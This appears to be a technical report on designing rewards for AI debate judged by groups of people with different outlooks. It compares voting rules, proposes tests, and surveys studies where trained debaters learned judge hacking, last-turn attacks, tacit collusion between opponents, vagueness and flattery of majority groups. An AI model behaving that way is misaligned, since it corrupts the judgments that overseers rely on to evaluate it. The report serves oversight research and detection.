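A designer has four options: accept a weighted average, give up diminishing returns, give up the zero-sum contest, or stop deriving one debater's score from the other's votes. The table applies one rule for each option to the example speeches and to a third speech that wins 95% of group A and 30% of group B.

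| Rule | One-group speech (90%, 10%) | Cross-group speech (60%, 55%) | Third speech (95%, 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per group | 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.625 |
| Double majority, three judges per group | 0 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Own lowest share (opponent's reward in brackets) | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.55 (0.40) | 0.30 (0.05) |
| Separate ratings, lowest group approval | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The last row assumes that the percentages are approval ratings for the speech itself, not votes for a winner.

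### Equal weight per group

Averaging the two group shares works like an evenly split jury. It ranks the cross-group speech above the one-group speech, but it ranks the third speech above both. Changing the weights doesn't fix this. The cross-group speech beats the third speech only if group A's weight is below about 0.42, but at those weights it loses to the mirror image of the third speech, which wins 30% of A and 95% of B.

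In other respects, this is the easiest rule to train with. Each judge a debater wins over raises its reward and lowers its opponent's by the same amount, so a debater gains by refuting a bad argument whichever group of judges it persuades. The debaters have nothing to gain by cooperating, because no outcome is better for both. The reward also changes with every vote, so alternative speeches often receive different rewards.

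Economic theory gives some support for keeping the contest zero-sum. Ravindran and Cui's *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) models persuaders who decide what evidence to produce for an audience that updates its beliefs correctly. If the persuaders' interests are directly opposed, they normally reveal every fact that could change the decision. This holds for two politicians competing for a majority of voters, and the same reasoning should extend to rewards that weight groups equally or require a double majority. The result applies only to facts, not to disputes over moral premises.

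The theory also describes how ideal players would end up playing, and trained models may not learn to play that way. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on a variant of debate in which one model argues and another estimates how likely the first model's claims are to be true. The models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses, although the game's theory predicted better results.

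An incentive to refute also does not guarantee honest refutation. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with zero-sum rewards. The critic learned to condemn every solution in emotive language. In longer debates, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, although the proposer's accuracy kept rising. The team attributed the problem to the critic having the last word and to a reward that always favoured attacking. As one remedy, they suggest penalising the critic heavily when the proposer can show that a criticism is spurious.

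### A double majority

Under a double majority, a debater gets 1 for winning both groups, −1 for losing both, and 0 if each debater wins one. The contest is zero-sum, but the reward is no longer concave, so the proof doesn't apply.

If three judges per group vote independently, a debater with an expected share *p* of a group's votes wins that group with probability *M*(*p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Its expected reward is the chance of winning both groups minus the chance of losing both, which simplifies to *M*(*p*<sub>A</sub>) + *M*(*p*<sub>B</sub>) − 1. The one-group speech wins group A with probability 0.972 and group B with probability 0.028, so its expected reward is 0. The cross-group speech wins them with probabilities 0.648 and 0.575, so its expected reward is about 0.22.

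The rule gives the cross-group speech only a slightly higher reward than the third speech. The gap is much larger with more judges. With 31 in each group, the cross-group speech gets about 0.58 and the third speech about 0.01, because a speech with 30% support almost never wins a group that large. With one judge per group, the rule gives the same ranking as equal weights.

The double majority favours spread-out support only for the debater who is ahead. The opponent of the cross-group speech has 40% of group A and 45% of group B, and an expected reward of −0.22. If it instead won 75% of group A and 10% of group B, its average share would still be 42.5%, but its expected reward would rise to −0.13. A losing debater therefore does better by holding on to one group and abandoning the other. This follows from the same symmetry as the proof, because a zero-sum rule that rewards the leader for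 spreading support must also reward the trailing debater for concentrating it. Since a model in self-play is often behind, it would practise both spreading and concentrating support.

Refuting an argument increases a debater's reward only if it changes which side wins a group. Persuading one more judge in group B changes that group's verdict only when the other two judges disagree, which happens 18% of the time after the one-group speech and about 50% of the time after the cross-group speech. The debaters have no incentive to cooperate tacitly, because a split panel gives both sides 0 and any other result helps one side and hurts the other.

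The main drawback is that the panel often splits, with each debater winning one group. This happens in about 95% of debates with the one-group speech, compared with 48% with the cross-group speech. Equal weights would give a single one-group speech something other than a tie 41% of the time. If the model writes eight alternatives that all resemble the one-group speech, and judges vote on each independently, there is a 64% chance that all eight earn 0 and the model learns nothing from them. The problem gets worse with more groups. With five groups, each evenly divided, a debater wins all five or loses all five in only 1 debate in 16.

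Larger groups make this trade-off harder. They separate the cross-group speech from the third speech more clearly, but a debater who persuades only 10% of a group almost never gets a win to learn from. One solution is to start training with equal weights and switch to a double majority once the debater wins a reasonable share of each group.

There is little evidence from training. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary debates that could end in a draw worked no better than training with no opponent, although a draw on a mathematics problem differs from a panel divided by moral outlook. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had copies of GPT-3.5 negotiate over books, hats and balls, and trained the model on its better-scoring games. Under strictly competitive scoring, positive scores were so rare that they also had to train on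 zero-scoring games that ended in a valid agreement. The model got better at reaching agreements with itself but didn't improve against GPT-4.

No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on a double majority, a supermajority or a unanimous verdict. Economists have studied related voting rules, but often with a single persuader. In *Persuading Voters* (2019), one sender tries to win a required number of votes, and in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025), a lobbyist tailors information to the committee member whose vote decides. *Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) studies opposed persuaders and unanimity, but the unanimity rule applies to the persuaders, who must all agree to stop providing information. Under that rule, the audience learns more when the persuaders' interests conflict more. A designer could borrow this idea by letting either debater extend a debate, within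 a limit.

### Giving each debater its own lowest share

This rule keeps the full cross-group reward, but the debate is no longer zero-sum. After the one-group speech, both debaters receive 0.10, because each has only 10% support in one of the groups. After the cross-group speech, the speaker receives 0.55 and the opponent 0.40. A debater receives a higher reward for spreading support across the groups, whether ahead or behind.

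With two groups, the two debaters' rewards add up to 1 minus the gap between the groups' shares. The total is 0.20 after the one-group speech and 0.95 after the cross-group speech. Both debaters therefore benefit when the groups vote alike, whichever side wins.

Debaters can do this by addressing both groups' concerns or by avoiding whatever divides them. Suppose a debate on assisted dying is so bland that half of each group backs each side. If each debater's reward is its own lowest share of support in either group, both receive 0.50. One of them then considers raising a strong objection that would increase its support in group A to 80% but reduce it in group B to 40%. Its reward would fall to 0.40, so it would learn not to mention the objection. The opponent's reward would fall further, to 0.20, so it has the same incentive to avoid the subject. Equal weights would instead raise the first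 debater's reward from 0.50 to 0.60, and a double majority would raise it from 0 to 0.25.

This can happen without the debaters communicating or planning. When one model plays both sides, training rewards the same avoidance in each role. Kovařík and Carey warned of this kind of arrangement, summarised as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". They expected it, for example, where both debaters lose if the debate is inconclusive.

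The incentive to refute also becomes one-sided. After the one-group speech, the opponent has 90% of group B and 10% of group A. Winning the rest of group B would add nothing to its reward, so it gains only from objections that group A would accept. A designer may want this, but it means the opponent will not make a decisive point that moves only group B.

The lowest share gives a useful reward more often than a double majority does. If three judges from each group hear the one-group speech, the observed lowest share is above zero 27% of the time, while a double majority gives a nonzero reward in 5% of debates. Negotiation experiments also suggest that models can learn quickly when rewards aren't strictly opposed. When Liao and colleagues scored each player only on its own items, the average self-play score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 points. When both players received the combined score, it rose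 from 0.7 to 12.1. But negotiators are supposed to reach a deal, whereas a debate fails if both sides do well by agreeing to avoid the hard question.

#### Subtracting part of the opponent's score

Liao and colleagues changed their game from cooperative to competitive by adding or subtracting a multiple of the other player's score. The same adjustment works here if each debater's reward is its own lowest share minus λ times its opponent's lowest share. At λ = 0, each debater gets its own lowest share. At λ = 1, the contest is zero-sum, and each debater's reward is the sum of its shares minus 1.

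| λ | One-group speech | Cross-group speech | Third speech | Bland debate (50%, 50%) | After the objection (80%, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

At λ = 0.5, the cross-group speech gets a higher reward than the third speech, and raising the objection increases the debater's reward. In these examples, both hold whenever λ is between one third and about 0.71. Other debates would have different limits, and in some, no value of λ would satisfy both conditions. The debaters still share an interest in closing the gap between groups, but it shrinks in proportion to 1 − λ.

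Raising λ won't necessarily improve the debate steadily. Ravindran and Cui found that their results hold approximately when persuaders' interests are almost directly opposed. When their interests are less opposed than that, making two persuaders disagree more can lead them to reveal less. A designer would have to compare several values of λ in training.

Another way to discourage cooperation is to train against an opponent whose weights stay fixed, since it can't learn to cooperate in return. But results on fixed opponents conflict. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) generated several responses, kept the best, and found that optimising the proposer this way against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both. Kenton and colleagues instead trained the model's weights and found that fixed critics worked no better than no critic.

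Other researchers have deliberately given two models a common goal. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes rewarding both debaters for reducing uncertainty about the correct answer, such as by supplying missing evidence and pointing out weaknesses on both sides. In *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), one model answers users, another gives it feedback, and both earn rewards for safe answers without excessive refusals. Neither approach transfers directly to a contested moral question, because the first needs a correct answer and the second needs an agreed standard for good answers.

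### Rating each speech separately

A designer can ask judges whether they approve of each speech instead of asking who won. A judge may approve of both or neither, so one debater's ratings no longer determine the other's. The software can then score each speech by the lowest approval share among the groups of judges, or by the geometric mean of those shares.

This gives each speech its own reward, and the cross-group speech scores much higher. Debaters gain less by cooperating, because their scores don't depend on how the votes divide. But if the opponent's rating doesn't affect a debater's reward, refuting the opponent helps only if judges rate the refutation itself highly. Judges' prior beliefs also affect how they rate argument quality, so group B may underrate even a fair argument for a conclusion it rejects.

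In *When does debate help a weak judge*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) designed a debate between two models that each proposed a solution, but dropped the format early on because debaters have no reason to engage with each other when the judge scores each one only on its own answer. For later training, they describe a compromise in which the debaters compete when they disagree, receive nothing when they agree on a correct answer, and both lose when they agree on a wrong one. The shared loss discourages them from protecting each other's mistakes, but it requires an answer key.

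Removing the opposing debater can make the judge less accurate. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, models chose which pixels of an image to reveal to a weak judge. As a lone persuader became better at choosing pixels, the judge's accuracy fell on all six versions of the task, by between 3.1% and 22.8%. With two opposed debaters, accuracy held steady. Having the judge compare speeches isn't enough to protect it if the debaters can't criticise each other. When Kenton and colleagues showed their judge two solutions at once and rewarded the one it preferred, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored one solution at a time.

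A designer can restore the incentive to refute by having judges rate both speeches after the whole debate and subtracting the opponent's score from the debater's own. Unlike the same subtraction with votes, this doesn't reduce to a plain sum, because the ratings of one speech don't determine the ratings of the other. If 50% of each group approves of the opponent's speech, the reward is −0.40 for the one-group speech, 0.05 for the cross-group speech and −0.20 for the third speech. The contest is zero-sum, and a debater still gets diminishing returns from approval of its own speech.

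However, attacks on the opponent bring back the incentive to divide the panel. Suppose 60% of group A and 50% of group B approve of the opponent's speech, so its score is the lower of the two, 0.50. An attack that lowers approval in group B by 10 points gains the attacker 0.10, but the same drop in group A gains nothing. The debater would learn to present its own case to everyone and aim its criticism at the group that already likes its opponent least. Subtracting the opponent's average approval instead would reward criticism equally in both groups, but the rewards would no longer add up to zero.

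## Testing what the reward teaches

The scores for the example speeches show only which of two finished speeches each rule favours. To learn what a model would write after thousands of debates under a rule, a designer has to train debaters under different rules and show the results to people who had no part in the training.

### A test procedure

1. Copy one starting model and train each copy under a different rule, such as a majority reward and the geometric mean of the group shares. Use the same questions, training judges and number of steps, and run each rule at least three times.
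2. Save each model at regular intervals.
3. Have every saved model argue both sides of a new set of questions against the same opponent, such as the starting model.
4. Recruit new human judges from groups A and B, and from a group C whose votes played no part in any reward. Don't tell them which rule produced which speech.
5. Mix in factual questions that have an answer key.

Repeated runs matter because the same training setup can give very different results, so with only one run per rule, the worse rule could easily look better. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) studied judge exploitation, which means winning by using a judge's errors or biases instead of by arguing better. In one set of four runs with the same model and judge, three reached a given level of exploitation after 51, 88 and 90 training steps, and the fourth hadn't reached it after 150.

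The opponent has to stay the same because a speech's vote share depends on the speech it competes against. Group C shows how well the training carries over to people the debater never trained on. The debater should gain some support there if it has learned to answer people's objections, and less if it has learned which phrases work on A and B. Group C has to differ from both A and B, since a group that usually votes with A will only repeat A's result.

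Two extra runs make the results easier to interpret. In the first, the designer rewards only group A's votes. If support in group A still doesn't rise, the training was too short or too weak to teach anything, and finding no difference between the rules means little. Wang used a similar control on mathematics problems. One model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points when an answer key supplied the reward but didn't clearly improve when a judge did, so the judge was the problem. A smaller model didn't clearly improve with either reward, so there may have been another cause in its case.

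In the second extra run, the designer reverses the group sizes, so the training panel has 40 judges from group A and 60 from group B.

Collecting the human verdicts is slow but feasible. Distinguishing 60% support from 50% again takes nearly 400 verdicts, but from each group for each rule. At 11 minutes per debate, that comes to about 420 hours for two rules and three groups. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,700 hours. Both figures assume that the verdicts are independent, so the designer should spread the verdicts over many judges and debates.

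### Five measures

| Measure | How to collect it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Support by group | Vote shares in A, B and C | Support rises in the largest group and falls in the others |
| Change of opinion by group | Each judge's opinion before and after the debate | The debater wins more votes but changes few minds |
| Factual accuracy | An answer key for factual questions, and fact-checks of claims in moral speeches | The debater wins more often when arguing for a false answer |
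| Specificity | Whether readers agree on what a speech's position means in concrete cases | Readers disagree more as training goes on |
| Gap between predicted and real verdicts | The vote share used in training minus the share among new judges, for each group | The gap widens |

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) offers a useful model for scoring change of opinion. It scores how much a listener's belief changes separately from the strategies used to change it, and aims for the largest change that still meets a minimum strategy score. Because the two scores are separate, a large change can't make up for dishonest strategies.

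The last measure applies when a model predicts the judges' votes during training, and it compares those predictions with the votes of new judges. Suppose the model predicts 56% support in group B early on, and support among new judges from that group is 55%. If the prediction later climbs to 72% while support among new judges is 54%, the debater has learned to raise the predicted vote without winning more actual votes.

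This can happen even if the predictor did well on ordinary speeches before training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* raises the same problem for human judges. The questions that trained debaters ask people may be very different from the ones people normally answer, and may be concentrated among the few that people get wrong.

### What flattery of the majority would look like

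The table uses invented results to show the pattern.

| Model | Support in A | Support in B | Support in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Majority reward, A larger | 72% | 38% | 45% |
| Majority reward, B larger | 40% | 70% | 46% |
| Geometric mean, A larger | 61% | 58% | 57% |
| Geometric mean, B larger | 60% | 59% | 57% |

Under the majority reward, the debater gains support in whichever group is largest and loses it in the other two. Under the geometric mean, it gains support in all three, and the group sizes hardly matter. Overall support on the training panel would be between 58% and 60% in all four runs, so a designer who watched only that number would miss the difference between the rewards.

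A gain in group A alone wouldn't prove flattery, because a good speech will mostly change minds there if the debate depends on a fact that only group A had wrong. The run with reversed group sizes helps separate the two explanations, since a debater that corrects A's mistake shouldn't start losing A's votes when A becomes the smaller group.

The judges' own opinions provide another check. If group A's judges increasingly say the debater argued better, but their opinions on the question don't change, the debater may only be telling them what they already believed.

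### How much the rule can matter

If speeches that persuade group A also persuade group B, every rule that rewards votes will favour much the same speeches. A simple model shows how much this overlap matters. Suppose a debater can write many speeches for one side, and the support they gain is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups. Let ρ be the correlation between a speech's gains in the two groups.

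If the designer selects speeches only for their gain in group A, the average gain in group B is ρ times as large. The two groups disagree about which of two random speeches is better with probability arccos(ρ)/π. If neither of two rules ever penalises a speech for doing better in both groups, the rules can rank a pair of speeches differently only when the groups disagree about that pair.

| ρ | Change in B for every 10 points gained in A | Pairs that the groups rank differently |
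|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | +5 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.5 | −5 | 67% |

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues for something close to the first row in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022). In survey experiments on American politics, people on opposite sides of an issue usually moved in the same direction after reading the same message. They moved by similar, small amounts, so people who had started far apart remained far apart.

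Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer's *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) gives more reason to expect the rule to matter. It found that moral reframing, or appealing to the audience's own moral values, makes people more open to positions they usually oppose. For example, conservatives were more receptive to same-sex marriage when the argument appealed to patriotism.

The two findings are compatible. Coppock compares how different groups respond to the same message, often an informational one, while Feinberg and Willer compare messages written around different values. A debater writes a huge number of alternative speeches in training, so it could discover moral reframing even if most of its early speeches affect both groups similarly.

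In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested language models on about 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Personalising the messages added little to their persuasiveness. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which is a good reason to measure accuracy alongside support.

*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) examined an online forum where people post an opinion and mark the comments that change their mind. Commenters were slightly more likely to succeed when their usual values were closer to the poster's. This is a correlation, and commenters chose whom to answer, so it doesn't show that adopting someone's values makes an argument more persuasive.

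These studies mostly concern changes in opinion, but the example speeches' vote shares also reflect what judges believed beforehand. If 88% of group A and 8% of group B already supported the side, the one-group speech moved each group by only 2 points. The rule matters only to the extent that alternative speeches for the same side affect the groups differently.

A designer can estimate ρ before training by having the starting model write about 100 speeches and collecting votes on each from both groups. With 20 votes per group on each speech, the designer would have to correct the estimate for sampling error. If speeches truly differed by about 8 points in each group, a correlation of 0.9 would appear as about 0.3. A high corrected value would suggest that the rules will differ little at first, but training could still lead the model to speeches that divide the groups.

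### Vagueness

A debater might win support across groups by saying so little that nobody objects. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) looks for this pattern in public discussions. The paper measures a proposal's ambiguity by asking varied readers whether the proposal would permit or prohibit specific cases. If a fraction *x* of readers think it permits a case, the case's disagreement score is 4*x*(1 − *x*). The proposal's ambiguity is the average of these scores over all cases.

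For example, suppose a speech says that assisted dying should be legal "with proper safeguards". One test case might be a patient with early dementia who signs a request to die at a later stage. If 27 of 30 readers think the position permits this, the score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. If 15 do, the score is 1, the maximum.

Dong and colleagues used language models to write the cases and play the readers. They applied the measure to four discussions on Pol.is, a website where people post short statements and vote on each other's. One discussion was about ride-hailing in Taiwan, and three were about climate policy in Austria. They used the voting record to identify two groups, then scored each statement's cross-group support as the share of supporters in the group that supported it less.

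Ambiguous statements did not win broader support, contrary to expectation, and the correlations were null or negative. One possible reason is that a vague proposal reassures neither side about what would happen in practice. In data from the Habermas Machine experiments, fewer people strongly agreed with the more ambiguous statements, and more people agreed slightly or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed little.

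This is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't settle what training would do. Nobody had rewarded the people on Pol.is for cross-group support. The correlation also describes statements in general, whereas training selects for the few speeches that score highest, and some of those could be vague even if most vague statements score badly. Other influences, such as which statements people chose to submit, may also have affected the result. In a test on 20 university speech policies, the simulated readers' scores correlated only moderately with those of real people (0.48), and the team didn't repeat that check on the public discussions.

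The Habermas Machine statements are closer to a trained debater's speeches, because software had already chosen them for predicted approval. But the result for them is less reassuring for a designer who uses a yes-or-no ballot. If vagueness mainly turns strong supporters into weak ones, the vote share will hardly fall, so the reward will do little to discourage vagueness.

The clearest sign of trouble would be speeches that become more ambiguous as the lowest group share rises. A direct check is to have judges vote, show them how the speech's position applies to several concrete cases, and have them vote again. Support that disappears on the second vote depended on vagueness. To fix this, the designer can base the reward on the second vote, let the opponent choose some of the cases, and record how strongly judges agree.

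Asking a model to rate how vague a speech sounds is an unreliable shortcut. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 policies in which decisive wording hid real disagreement and loose wording hid agreement. When a model rated the policies directly, its ratings put them in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

### Judge exploitation

Judge exploitation is hard to detect from votes because a trick that works on everyone can produce the same votes as an argument that persuades everyone. If a misleading style of speech gained 8.6 percentage points in every group, the cross-group speech's lowest share would rise from 0.55 to about 0.64, and support in group C would also rise.

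The figure of 8.6 points comes from an experiment in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026). Each of 369 people read one AI debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical strategy aimed at a common bias in human judgment. The team gave the strategies to the correct side in some debates and to the wrong side in others. The strategies shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

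Only 30% of judges could say which side had used a strategy. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Speaking order mattered even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so a designer should have each side speak first in half the debates.

Liu and colleagues told the models which strategies to use, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce those strategies. They also kept only debates in which the strategy swayed at least one of six model judges, which may have made the effect larger. But a debater in training would go through a similar selection, with far more attempts.

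Wang's experiments show how quickly models can learn to exploit the weaknesses of model judges. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems, with no opponent and a judge that couldn't see the answer key. In 12 pairings of model and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points, but the judges accepted a larger share of the answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded the acceptance rate. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

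Judges that were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were exploited more (correlation −0.69). Larger judges from the same model family were fooled less, but size alone was a poor guide. Late in training, three judges from different families, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the same small model's wrong answers. A designer should therefore test each judge's accuracy instead of relying on its size.

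The weakest judges' rate of accepting wrong answers rose halfway from its initial level to 100% in about 20 training steps. The strongest judges took about 90 steps or more to reach their halfway point. Debate may slow this down, as it did in the Google DeepMind experiments, but a designer should still start testing within the first few dozen steps.

Exploitation shows most clearly on factual questions. The designer can assign the trained debater the true answer in half of the debates and the false answer in the rest. If the debater wins more often overall but the judges become no more accurate, it has probably learned to exploit them.

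Liu and colleagues suggest reducing exploitation by having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they vote. In their experiment, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave explanations. The people who focused on evidence may have been more careful readers, so the suggestion needs to be tested separately. A longer debate can also help, as Kenton and colleagues found that letting Alice reply to Bob's critique partly made up for a weaker judge.

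### Errors shared by a whole panel

Larger panels even out chance errors but not errors the judges share. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) addresses this problem. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. It also predicts that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias, which is consistent with Carro and colleagues' own panels, where extra AI judges didn't improve accuracy.

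The paper also stresses how a jury performs on the worst claims a debater could find, not just on typical ones, and training tends to push debaters toward the worst ones.

Diversity is hard to achieve with model judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that juries drawn from several model families still did worse than they would have if the judges' errors had been independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Some questions are hard for every model, but differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the accuracy that Kohli's nine-judge panel lost to shared errors.

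Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right. According to *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), models that are unsure of an answer are better at predicting what other models will say than at identifying the truth. Judges may also share a bias towards the debater. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that model judges favour models similar to themselves, so at least some of the judges should come from a different family than the debater.

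Averaging can also carry one judge's blind spot into the panel's score. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had three models grade chatbot replies in conversations about mental health. One judge marked 9.7% of the replies to people in crisis as failures, while another marked 30.8%. An average of the three scores includes the first judge's leniency on the replies where strictness matters most. The study compared the judges with only one psychologist, so it is better evidence that the judges differed than of which one was right.

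A designer can look for errors that the model judges share by giving the same speeches to the model panel and to new human judges. If the models agree with one another but increasingly disagree with the humans, they probably share an error. The designer can address this by choosing judges that make different mistakes on questions with known answers, and by keeping some humans on the panel.

People can also share errors, which comparing their answers will not reveal. UK AISI proposes letting one debater overrule a small fraction of human answers, so that the other debater wins only if its argument still holds without those answers. The designer then has to assume how often people are wrong, but there is no agreement on what counts as an error on a contested moral question.

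### Badly drawn groups

The lowest group share depends on where the designer draws the boundaries. Suppose group B's 40 judges belong to two communities of 20 each, B1 and B2. The cross-group speech wins 55% of group B, but that could be 90% of B1 and 20% of B2. A plainer speech that wins 45% of each community does worse in group B as a whole but better in B2.

| Speech | A | B1 | B2 | Lowest share, B as one group | Lowest share, B split in two |
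|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-group speech | 60% | 90% | 20% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Plainer speech | 60% | 45% | 45% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If the designer treats group B as one group, the cross-group speech earns the higher reward, and the average hides B2's opposition. Splitting the group gives the plainer speech the higher reward, but it also lets 20 judges keep the reward low.

Wrong labels do a different kind of damage. Suppose 40 judges carry the label B, but some of them really vote like group A.

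| Judges labelled B who vote like A | Lowest share, one-group speech | Lowest share, cross-group speech |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.58 |

At 60%, the people labelled B have the same mix of outlooks as the whole panel, so the labels carry no information about outlook. The rule still looks like a cross-group rule, but in this example it gives the same reward as a plain average.

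Large differences between judges in the same labelled group are a sign that the group is badly drawn. To check for them, the designer can regroup the new judges by how they vote on a separate set of questions, then recalculate the lowest share of support that any group gives the speeches in the test. If that share falls sharply, there was opposition within the original groups that their overall shares didn't show.

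Some of that fall may be due to chance, because the lowest share comes out too low when the groups are small. The designer should therefore confirm any new division with a second set of judges before training on it.
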